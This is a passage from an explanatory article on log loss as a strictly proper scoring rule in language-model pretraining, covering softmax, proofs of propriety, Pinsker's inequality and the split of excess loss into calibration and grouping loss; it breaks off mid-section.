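# Log loss as a strictly proper scoring rule for next-token prediction

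## What does a language model predict, and how is it scored?

Log loss scores a probability forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Developers of large language models minimise it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average only by stating the true probabilities. That gives some reason to hope that words to which a language model gives a 70% chance turn up about 70% of the time. How far the hope is justified depends on what exactly the model forecasts and which text supplies the outcomes.

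### Tokens, contexts and the softmax

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the previous words. In its example, the context (the text so far) is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as fragments that may each be a token. This lets a model handle rare words by assembling them from common parts. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens available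 to it, and its output is a probability for every token in that list.

The probabilities come from a simple last step. A neural network turns the context into a list of numbers, a vector, and the model also stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token a score, its logit. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

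$$q(x \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_{y} e^{z_y}}$$

Here $c$ is the context, $z_x$ is the logit of token $x$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking the exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities the same. No token gets a probability of exactly zero.

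The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. After "So long and thanks for all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This chain rule works for a text of any length, so a next-token predictor also defines a probability distribution over whole texts. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) calls the two descriptions nearly equivalent. The exception is a predictor that gives some probability to the text never ending.

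### Log loss on real text

Suppose the next token in the document is "all", to which the model gave probability 0.44. The log loss for this prediction is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the next token had been "that", which the model gave probability 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. The loss is zero when the token that occurs had probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The probabilities of the other tokens do not affect the loss for that prediction.

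Over a corpus, meaning a body of text with $N$ tokens, developers take the average:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln q(x_i \mid c_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the token that occurred and $c_i$ its context. This average goes by the name of cross-entropy. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, adding up the losses of the single tokens gives the log loss of the text as a whole: 0.82 for "all" and 0.26 for "the" make 1.08, which is −ln 0.34. Lowering the average loss on next tokens therefore means raising the probability of the entire corpus.

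The contexts $c_i$ in the formula all come from the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin explain this with a guessing game named after Claude Shannon, who formalised text prediction in the late 1940s along with the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After each guess, right or wrong, the first player reveals the correct word, so the guesser always has the true text so far. Pretraining works the same way. If the document reads "So long and thanks for the" and the model gave the final "the" a probability of only 0.33, its loss on that word is 1.11. The context for the next prediction then contains "the", even though the model rated "all" higher.

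To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. After a few steps, the model is conditioning on its own output, and an odd token, once drawn, stays in the context for every later prediction. Pretraining never scores predictions conditioned on the model's own output.

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Pretraining can be very large: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. Chat assistants then go through further training, including instruction tuning on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions. The further training can change the model's probabilities, so most of what follows concerns base models.

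### What the true probabilities are

A predicted probability can only be accurate if there is a true probability for it to match. It isn't obvious that one exists for text, but researchers usually assume it does. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) explicitly assumes that a true distribution $P^*$ generated the corpus one token at a time, and that the model's purpose is to approximate $P^*$. This $P^*$ is the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text, and the corpus is treated as a sample from it.

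The true conditional probabilities then follow by division, which is also how *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) arrives at its next-token distribution:

$$P^*(x \mid c) = \frac{P^*(\text{text begins with } c \text{ and then } x)}{P^*(\text{text begins with } c)}$$

Suppose 4% of texts under the training distribution begin with "The cat", 3% with "The cat sat" and 1% with "The cat slept". Then the true probability of the next word after "The cat" is 75% for "sat" and 25% for "slept".

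Suppose only one text in the corpus begins with "The cat", and it continues with "slept". In the corpus, "slept" follows "The cat" 100% of the time, but its true probability is still 25%, because the formula divides two probabilities that belong to the distribution and don't depend on which texts were sampled. Having so few examples is normal, since almost any context longer than a sentence or two occurs once or never. Older language models, called n-gram models, estimated probabilities by counting which word had followed the last few, and as *Context Collapse* notes, they ran into data sparsity: the longer the context, the fewer the examples to count.

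A model that had memorised the corpus and gave "slept" nearly 100% would have almost no loss on that line. On fresh text from the same distribution, its loss would be very high, because "sat" comes up three times out of four. The average loss on the corpus therefore only approximates the expected loss under $P^*$, which is what developers want to know. They estimate it on text that they have kept out of training.

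The assumption is a bit stronger than it looks, because the training distribution has to cover texts that people could have written as well as the ones they did write. If it covered only the pages that exist on the web, a context that occurs on a single page would have one continuation, with probability 1, and no next token could have a probability of 25%. Including possible texts seems reasonable, but nobody can observe such a distribution directly, so nobody can look up the true probability of a given token after a given long context. It is possible, however, to collect many predictions and compare them with what happened.

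### Scoring a forecaster

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and it stays dry, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, and the day can't be repeated to check it. A scoring rule is a formula that takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats this number as a reward, so a forecaster who quotes a distribution $P$ receives $S(P, x)$ when the event $x$ happens. Log loss flips the sign, so lower is better. The 70% forecast has a log loss of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

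Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the first of the classic rules in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Many of the scoring systems then in use worried him because a forecaster could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by saying what he thought would happen. Brier's rule adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what didn't. The 70% forecast scores 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that gives probability 1 to something that doesn't happen.

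He tried the rule on ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times, and they scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, or 0.44 by saying 20%. Ruling out rain on all ten days would have been correct seven times but scored 0.60. So a forecaster without skill does best by giving the overall frequency of rain, and one with some skill can improve on that score by using it.

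Gneiting and Raftery credit the logarithmic score to I. J. Good, in 1952. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. The term "proper scoring rule" came later, and statisticians were using it by the late 1960s, according to Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. The next section proves that log loss is a proper scoring rule.

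### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

A score combines several qualities of a forecast, including calibration, into one number. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that one can't judge calibration from a single forecast, only from a large and varied set.

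The table below is an invented example, much too short for a real test, with three forecasters facing the same ten days.

| Day | Outcome | Varying forecast of rain | Constant forecast of rain | Overconfident forecast of rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | rain | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | rain | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | dry | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | rain | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | dry | 20% | 50% | 1% |
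| 6 | dry | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 7 | dry | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 8 | rain | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | dry | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | rain | 80% | 50% | 99% |

The varying forecast is calibrated because it rained on four of the five days given an 80% chance of rain and on one of the five given 20%. The constant forecast is also calibrated, since it rained on five of the ten days, but it gives only the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The overconfident forecast separates rainy days from dry ones as well as the varying forecast does, but it is badly calibrated because it rained on only 80% of the days given 99%.

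The average log loss is 0.50 for the varying forecast, 0.69 for the constant one and 0.93 for the overconfident one. In this case, a forecaster who knows something about the weather but overstates it does worse than one who knows nothing and says so. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes.

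Real forecasts rarely take just two round values, so the usual check groups them into ranges. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues reproduces one that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920, covering 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. With only 15 cases, though, one or two more or fewer wet days would change that percentage considerably.

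A language model that ignores the context and gives every token its overall frequency in the training distribution is like the constant weather forecast. If 4% of all tokens are "the", the model always gives "the" a probability of 4%, and over many predictions "the" turns up 4% of the time. The model is calibrated, but it can't write a sentence. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, and the interesting case is a model that is calibrated and also makes sharp, context-dependent predictions.

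Log loss has its lowest expected value at the true conditional probabilities. But *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) notes that a model can't be expected to reach that optimum in practice, because optimisation, data and what the model can express are all limited. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability after the prompt "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" That number is the probability that a text with this beginning continues with "Charles", which may not be the probability that Charles Darwin wrote the book. *Express Your Doubts* takes the position, in its subtitle, that probabilistic models of the world should not be based on token probabilities. People interpret the numbers in both ways, and also apply them to whole paragraphs and to prompts unlike anything in the corpus. Which of these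 probabilities does training on log loss make trustworthy?

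## Why does log loss reward the true probabilities?

Suppose that after the words "The cat sat on the", the next word is "sofa" with probability 0.7, "mat" with probability 0.2 and "roof" with probability 0.1. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average log loss of 0.802. A model that assigns 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 has a lower loss when the next word is "sofa", but its average is higher, at 0.956. Any forecast other than the true probabilities has an average above 0.802.

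### Proper and strictly proper scores

For a given context, let $p(x)$ be the true probability of token $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability that the model states. If a scoring rule charges a loss $S(q, x)$ when $x$ occurs, the expected loss is the average over all tokens, weighted by how likely each one really is:

$$S(q; p) = \sum_x p(x)\, S(q, x)$$

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if

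$$S(p; p) \le S(q; p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a proper rule, no forecast beats the truth on average. Under a strictly proper rule, every other forecast does worse. The inequality has to hold for every possible $p$, because whoever picks the rule doesn't know the truth in advance.

Economists use strictly proper scoring rules to get people to reveal what they believe. In that case $p$ is the forecaster's private opinion, and only reporting it honestly gives the forecaster the best expected score. Statisticians use the same rules to fit models to data, as in training a language model, and then $p$ is the distribution that the data came from.

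Log loss is the rule $S(q, x) = -\ln q(x)$, measured in nats. Switching to base 2 gives bits and divides every loss by 0.693, which doesn't change which forecast is best.

### The proof

The expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x) \ln q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{excess loss } D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

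The entropy is the average loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities $p$. It doesn't depend on the forecast $q$, so changing the forecast can't lower it. The excess loss, or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the additional average loss from stating $q$ instead of $p$. Log loss is strictly proper because this excess is positive for every $q$ other than $p$, a result known as Gibbs' inequality.

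The proof needs one property of the logarithm, which is that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. (The line $t - 1$ touches the logarithm at 1, and the logarithm bends downwards away from it on both sides.) For each token with $p(x) > 0$, set $t = q(x)/p(x)$, multiply both sides by $p(x)$ and add up:

$$-D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q(x) - \sum_x p(x) \le 0$$

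The last step holds because the $p(x)$ add up to 1 and the $q(x)$, over the same tokens, add up to at most 1. So the excess is never negative, and it is zero only if $q(x) = p(x)$ for every token that can occur. In that case the $q(x)$ for those tokens add up to 1, so the model gives every other token zero probability and $q$ equals $p$ everywhere.

In the example, the excess is 0.956 − 0.802, or 0.154 nats. It breaks down as follows:

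| Next token | True probability | Overconfident forecast | Loss when stating the truth | Loss of the overconfident forecast | Effect on the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sofa | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.105 | −0.176 |
| mat | 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.609 | 2.659 | +0.210 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.303 | 3.507 | +0.120 |
| Average | | | 0.802 | 0.956 | +0.154 |

The overconfident model's loss is about 0.25 nats lower when "sofa" comes up, but more than 1 nat higher when one of the other two does. The other two come up 30% of the time, which is often enough to make its average loss higher.

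### Two scores that fail

Many reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the token that occurred, so it is also higher when the forecaster puts more probability on what happens. On average, stating the true probabilities scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, while claiming that "sofa" is certain scores 0.70.

Under the linear score, each point of probability on "sofa" adds the same amount to the average score, no matter how much is already there. That amount is always more than a point on "mat" adds, so the average score is highest when all the probability is on "sofa". Under log loss, adding a small amount of probability to a token lowers the average loss at a rate of $p(x)/q(x)$, which shrinks as $q(x)$ grows. For the overconfident forecast, the rate is 0.78 for "sofa" and 2.86 for "mat", so moving some probability from "sofa"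 to "mat" lowers the average loss. When $q$ equals $p$, the rate is 1 for every token, so moving probability between tokens can't lower the average loss.

Gneiting and Raftery list the linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". They find the same flaw in a score that meteorologists proposed in 1999, which sums the forecast probability in a neighbourhood of the observed value.

The zero-one score is 1 if the token with the highest stated probability occurs and 0 otherwise. The true probabilities score 0.7 on average, but so does any other forecast that ranks "sofa" first, including 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The zero-one score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Its average over many predictions is accuracy, so selecting a model for accuracy does not ensure that its probabilities are accurate.

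### How one observed token affects the others

The log loss of a prediction depends only on the probability assigned to the token that occurred, and almost every long context occurs only once. So if the text says "sofa", it may seem that the model could never learn that "mat" should have had a probability of 0.2.

Log loss rewards the true probabilities partly because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Without that constraint, a forecaster could give every token probability 1 and never have any loss. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, treats this as an objection to using the log rule to justify the laws of probability, since the rule only makes sense for someone who already accepts them. In a language model, the softmax enforces these laws. Giving more probability to "sofa" leaves less for the other tokens, which raises the loss when one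 of them turns up.

The effect is visible in single training steps. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With log loss and a softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is simply $q(x)$ for the tokens that did not occur and $q(x) - 1$ for the one that did. A step therefore raises the logit of the token that occurred and lowers all the others, each in proportion to its own probability. For the overconfident forecast, the changes (times a small step size) are:

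| Token that occurs | How often | Change for "sofa" | Change for "mat" | Change for "roof" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sofa | 70% | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| mat | 20% | −0.90 | +0.93 | −0.03 |
| roof | 10% | −0.90 | −0.07 | +0.97 |
| Average | | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.07 |

A single step moves the forecast toward whichever token occurred, but the average change for each token is $p(x) - q(x)$. This lowers "sofa" from 0.9, raises the other two, and is zero when the forecast is exactly right.

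The table covers a context that comes up many times. Real contexts don't, but a network computes the logits for every context from the same parameters, so a training step on one passage also shifts its predictions for similar passages. Suppose a network makes the same prediction $q$ for a thousand different passages about animals settling down for a nap, each occurring once. If "sofa" comes next in 700 of them, "mat" in 200 and "roof" in 100, its average loss is $-0.7 \ln q(\text{sofa}) - 0.2 \ln q(\text{mat}) - 0.1 \ln q(\text{roof})$. This is the same expression as before, so it has the same minimum.

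In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) write the expected loss over texts as a sum over positions, where each term is the expected score of the next-token forecast, averaged over contexts from real text. With a strictly proper rule, the total is lowest only when every forecast matches the true conditional probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of contexts and outcomes, its average score is lowest only at the true conditional distribution.

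The theorem makes an exception for contexts that together have probability zero under the training distribution. This is unavoidable because the model's predictions in those contexts don't affect its loss.

### The best forecast under partial information

Similar passages rarely have identical true probabilities. Suppose that in half of the thousand passages "sofa" has a true probability of 0.9, because an earlier sentence places the animal in a living room, and in the other half it has 0.5. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has to give one probability $q$ to "sofa" in all of them. Its expected loss is

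$$\tfrac12\left[-0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln(1-q)\right] + \tfrac12\left[-0.5 \ln q - 0.5 \ln(1-q)\right] = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The best forecast is the average of the possibilities, weighted by how often each applies. It is wrong for every single passage, but "sofa" does follow 70% of the time. The argument works for every strictly proper rule, because an expected score is always a weighted sum with the true probabilities as the weights, and averaging over the possible weights gives the same result as using the average weights.

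The model that always predicts 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. One that takes the living room into account, predicting 0.9 or 0.5 as appropriate, has an average loss of 0.509. Log loss therefore favours using any clue in the context that bears on the next token and predicting the average over whatever the clues don't determine.

True conditional probabilities are averages in the same sense. Each text that begins with "The cat" has one definite third word, and the earlier 75% for "sat" reflects that the first two words don't reveal which text it is.

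### The curve behind every proper score

Strict propriety also has a geometric explanation, which shows how to construct other strictly proper rules. With two outcomes, "sofa" and anything else, each forecast's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the true probability $t$ of "sofa". For a forecast of 0.7, the line falls from 1.204 at $t = 0$, where "sofa" never comes and the loss is always −ln 0.3, to 0.357 at $t = 1$.

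The entropy, which is the expected loss of a forecaster who always knows $t$, forms an arch that starts at 0, rises to 0.693 in the middle and returns to 0. The line for the forecast 0.7 touches this arch at $t = 0.7$ and lies above it everywhere else. At $t = 0.5$, the line is at 0.780 and the arch is at 0.693, so forecasting 0.7 there adds an excess loss of 0.087. Every forecast's line is tangent to the arch at the point where $t$ equals the forecast, so the lowest line at any given $t$ belongs to the forecast that equals $t$.

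The same construction works for any curve that bends downwards throughout, not only the entropy of log loss. The tangent at each forecast gives the two losses at its ends, $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and the resulting rule is strictly proper. The curve $2t(1-t)$ gives Brier's rule. If the curve has a straight stretch, all forecasts along it share a tangent and get the same losses, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The curve for the zero-one score consists of two straight pieces that meet at $t = 0.5$.

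Conversely, every proper rule comes from such a curve, subject to some technical conditions. John McCarthy stated a version for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's version rigorous and proved a general theorem that also covers continuous outcomes. They treat scores as rewards, so in their paper the curve bends upwards and the tangents lie below it.

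### Why it is the logarithm

There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, one for each strictly convex function. Log loss stands out because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score isn't local, since it also depends on the probabilities given to the outcomes that didn't occur.

For more than two outcomes, log loss is essentially the only proper rule that is local. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) credits this result to *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) and gives the general form as $a(x) - \lambda \ln q(x)$ with $\lambda > 0$. Since $\lambda$ only sets the units and $a(x)$ depends only on the outcome, neither affects which forecast is best.

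McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a short proof for losses that apply the same smooth function $f$ to the predicted probability of whichever token occurs. Suppose there are three tokens with true probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. If the rule is proper, the expected loss has its minimum at the true probabilities, so moving a tiny amount of predicted probability from one token to another can't change it to first order. That requires $p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2)$. Since this must hold for any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1, $x f'(x)$ must be the same number for all $x$ between 0 and 1. If we call that number $-\lambda$, then $f'(x) = -\lambda/x$, so $f(x)$ is $-\lambda \ln x$ plus a constant. With only two tokens, the probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the condition only links $p$ with $1 - p$, and Brier's rule satisfies it too.

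McCutcheon credits the theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who published it in 1966, and shows that it holds without assuming that $f$ is smooth.

McCutcheon argues that locality is good in itself, using an example in which somebody tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice agree that heads has a 70% chance. Amy thinks that the die, if rolled, has a one in three chance of landing on six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Brier's rule gives Amy a worse score than Beatrice, 0.14 against 0.135, because her probabilities for the two outcomes that didn't happen are less even. Log loss gives both of them 0.357. I find it hard to say what Amy did wrong, and McCutcheon thinks there is no good answer.

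Gneiting and Raftery call the general case for locality "subject to debate", because atmospheric scientists often prefer rules that give credit for a near miss, such as a forecast of 20 degrees when the temperature is 21. Log loss gives no such credit, even to a model that put most of its probability on "couch" when the word is "sofa".

The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that under log loss it is "an unforgivable sin" to give probability zero to a very unlikely event that then happens, because the loss is infinite. McCutcheon replies that the penalty is fair, since such a forecaster would accept any bet against the event, and that it is easy to avoid. Even an outcome given one chance in a trillion gives a loss of only about 40 bits, or 28 nats. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the objection has little force for language models.

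For text, locality has a large practical advantage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Applying Brier's rule to whole texts would require summing the squared probabilities of all of them. Log loss requires only the probability of the text in the corpus, which the model computes by multiplying 1,000 next-token probabilities. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason why log loss dominates language modelling. They apply Brier's rule to one token at a time, which avoids this sum. Since the log loss of a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, training on next tokens is the same as training on whole texts with a strictly proper rule. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model's distribution over texts is the training distribution.

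### From excess loss to distance

An excess of 0.154 nats doesn't say much about how far off the probabilities are. A more readable measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. For the overconfident forecast it is 0.2, from the 0.9 that should have been 0.7. Pinsker's inequality, named after the mathematician Mark Pinsker, connects the two:

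$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p \,\|\, q)}$$

In the example, the bound is √0.077, or 0.28, which is indeed above 0.2.

The proof of Pinsker's inequality splits the tokens into two groups, those to which the model gives too little probability and the rest. The total variation distance is the first group's true probability $a$ minus its stated probability $b$. Merging the tokens within each group never increases the excess loss, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. The slope of the excess with respect to $b$ is $(b - a)/(b(1-b))$. Since $b(1-b)$ is at most ¼, the slope has magnitude at least $4|a-b|$. The excess is zero at $b = a$, so integrating from there shows that it is at least $2(a-b)^2$. Solving for $|a-b|$ gives Pinsker's inequality.

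The same bound holds for averages over contexts, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. If a model's average excess loss is 0.02 nats per token, its mean total variation distance from the true probabilities is at most √0.01, or 0.1. Because of the square root, the excess loss must fall to a quarter of its value to halve this bound. The average can be small even when forecasts are very bad in a few contexts, so the bound gives little information about any particular context.

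No scoring rule has total variation distance as its excess loss, although training on that distance directly would be simpler. For a fixed forecast, the expected loss is a straight line in the true probability $t$, so the difference between the excess losses of two forecasts must be a straight line too. But for the forecasts 0.3 and 0.6, the difference between their distances from $t$ is flat up to 0.3, rises until 0.6 and is flat again. Total variation belongs to a large family of measures called f-divergences, and Waghmare and Ziegel report that KL divergence is the only member of that family that corresponds to a proper scoring rule.

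### Why nobody can read the excess off the loss

Pinsker's inequality would bound the error in a model's probabilities if we knew the model's excess loss. But training only gives us the total loss, which is the entropy of the text plus the excess, and the entropy is unknown because computing it requires the true probabilities.

In the passages about napping animals, a model that always gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.611. If 0.7 is the true probability in every passage, the model is perfect and its excess loss is zero. If the true probability is 0.9 in half of the passages and 0.5 in the other half, its excess loss is 0.102 and its predictions are off by 0.2 on average. In both cases the loss is 0.611 and "sofa" follows 70% of the time, so telling them apart requires finding the clue about the living room.

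Differences between models are easier to interpret. If two models have expected losses of 2.00 and 1.95 nats per token on the same distribution, the entropy cancels and the second has 0.05 less excess loss. Since excess loss can't be negative, the first model's must be at least 0.05. A better model therefore gives a lower bound on a worse model's excess loss, but there is no known upper bound because nobody knows how much better a model could get.

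Comparing models by log loss only works if they are scored on the same text. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the situations are, since weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others. Similarly, a model may have a lower loss on legal boilerplate than on poetry because boilerplate is more repetitive.

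### What the proof assumes

Strict propriety concerns expected loss, but developers minimise the average loss on a finite corpus. In the simplest case, where a model has a fixed set of parameters and some setting of them gives the true distribution exactly, Gneiting and Raftery note that the setting with the lowest average loss on the sample approaches the true one as the sample grows. Neither condition is guaranteed for a neural network trained on text, which is one reason to check calibration on held-out text.

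The proof also keeps $p$ fixed while $q$ varies, so it assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose a newspaper prints the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors' reactions make the bank fail with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then accurate, but the newspaper's average log loss is 0.693 if it prints 50% and 0.056 if it prints 1% or 99%. It therefore gets a lower loss by printing forecasts that make the outcome nearly certain. Pretraining avoids this problem because the corpus exists before training starts, so the model's predictions don't change the next word in a document.

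The word "reward" comes from a literature about people. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a rational agent who receives a penalty and chooses a forecast to keep it small. A model in pretraining receives no payment and makes no such choice. Gradient descent changes its parameters, and the changes that lower the loss move its predicted probabilities toward the true ones on average. This doesn't require the model to want a low loss or to hold an opinion that differs from the probabilities it outputs.

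## Does a low loss, short of the minimum, make a model calibrated?

Strict propriety guarantees accurate probabilities only at the exact minimum of the expected loss, which no real model reaches. Calibration is a weaker property than having every probability right, so a model can be calibrated even when its loss is far above the minimum. A model's calibration can also get worse as its loss moves closer to the minimum.

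### Two parts of the excess loss

Collect all the contexts in which a model gives the same forecast $q$, and let $r$ be the average of the true probabilities $p$ over those contexts. In a large sample, $r$ is how often each token actually follows. The model is calibrated if $r = q$ for every forecast it gives. The average excess loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(p \,\|\, q)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(r \,\|\, q)]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(p \,\|\, r)]}_{\text{grouping loss}}$$

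This is because, in a single context, $D(p \,\|\, q) - D(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{r(x)}{q(x)}$. Within a group, $r$ and $q$ are the same in every context and only $p$ varies, so averaging over the group replaces $p$ with its average, $r$. This gives $\sum_x r(x) \ln \frac{r(x)}{q(x)}$, which is the calibration loss.

Half of the passages about napping animals mention a living room. The true probability that "sofa" comes next is 0.9 in those passages and 0.5 in the others. The table compares four models on all of these passages, counting only whether the next word is "sofa".

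| Forecast with / without a living room | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Entropy | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.509 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.102 | 0.509 | 0.765 |
| 0.97 / 0.6 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.509 | 0.546 |
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 |

The model that gives 0.7 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is still 0.102 nats above the minimum. All of that excess is grouping loss, because the model treats two kinds of passage as one. The model that gives 0.97 and 0.6 has a lower total loss because telling the passages apart reduces its loss more than overconfidence increases it. Its calibration is worse, since "sofa" follows 90% of the time when it forecasts 97% and 50% of the time when it forecasts 60%.

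Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived a split of this kind for every strictly proper score with finitely many outcomes. Meteorologists already knew it for the Brier score. He warns that one can't say in general how a score will rank two unreliable forecasts, even if one is better informed, because more information can make up for less reliability.

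The version with a separate grouping loss comes from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach in 2015. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates grouping loss with a classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated. But if everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the other subgroup do, 60% is the wrong risk for every person in the group.

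Calibration loss is the easier part to measure. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that it equals the most that post-processing can lower the loss, where post-processing means applying a fixed function to the stated probabilities. The best function replaces each forecast with the frequency observed after it. In the table, it would turn 0.97 into 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.5. It can't improve the model that gives 0.7 everywhere, because that forecast is the same whether or not the passage mentions a living room.

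Grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so only lower bounds are available. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases that got the same forecast, split them by some feature of the input, and compare the outcome frequencies in each part. If "sofa" follows 90% of the time in one half and 50% in the other, there is grouping loss, and a finer split might reveal more. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

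Grouping by forecast is simple with two outcomes, but a language model outputs tens of thousands of probabilities at once and practically never the same list twice. Grouping contexts by their exact forecasts would put each one in its own group, so $r$ would equal $p$ and the entire excess would count as calibration loss. Researchers usually run a less demanding check, either on the probabilities of one token at a time (classwise calibration) or on only the token with the highest probability in each context (top-label calibration). The top-label check turns every prediction into a yes/no question about whether the model's top token came next.

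Neither part of the excess loss can be negative, so the calibration loss is at most the excess loss. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average total variation distance between a model's forecasts and the observed frequencies. But an excess of 1 nat per token only limits that distance to 0.71, out of a maximum of 1, which is almost no information. Nobody knows the excess of a real model either, so any useful guarantee of calibration has to come from something other than this bound.

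### A minimum that is miscalibrated

A model with the lowest loss its architecture allows can still be miscalibrated if the architecture cannot represent the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

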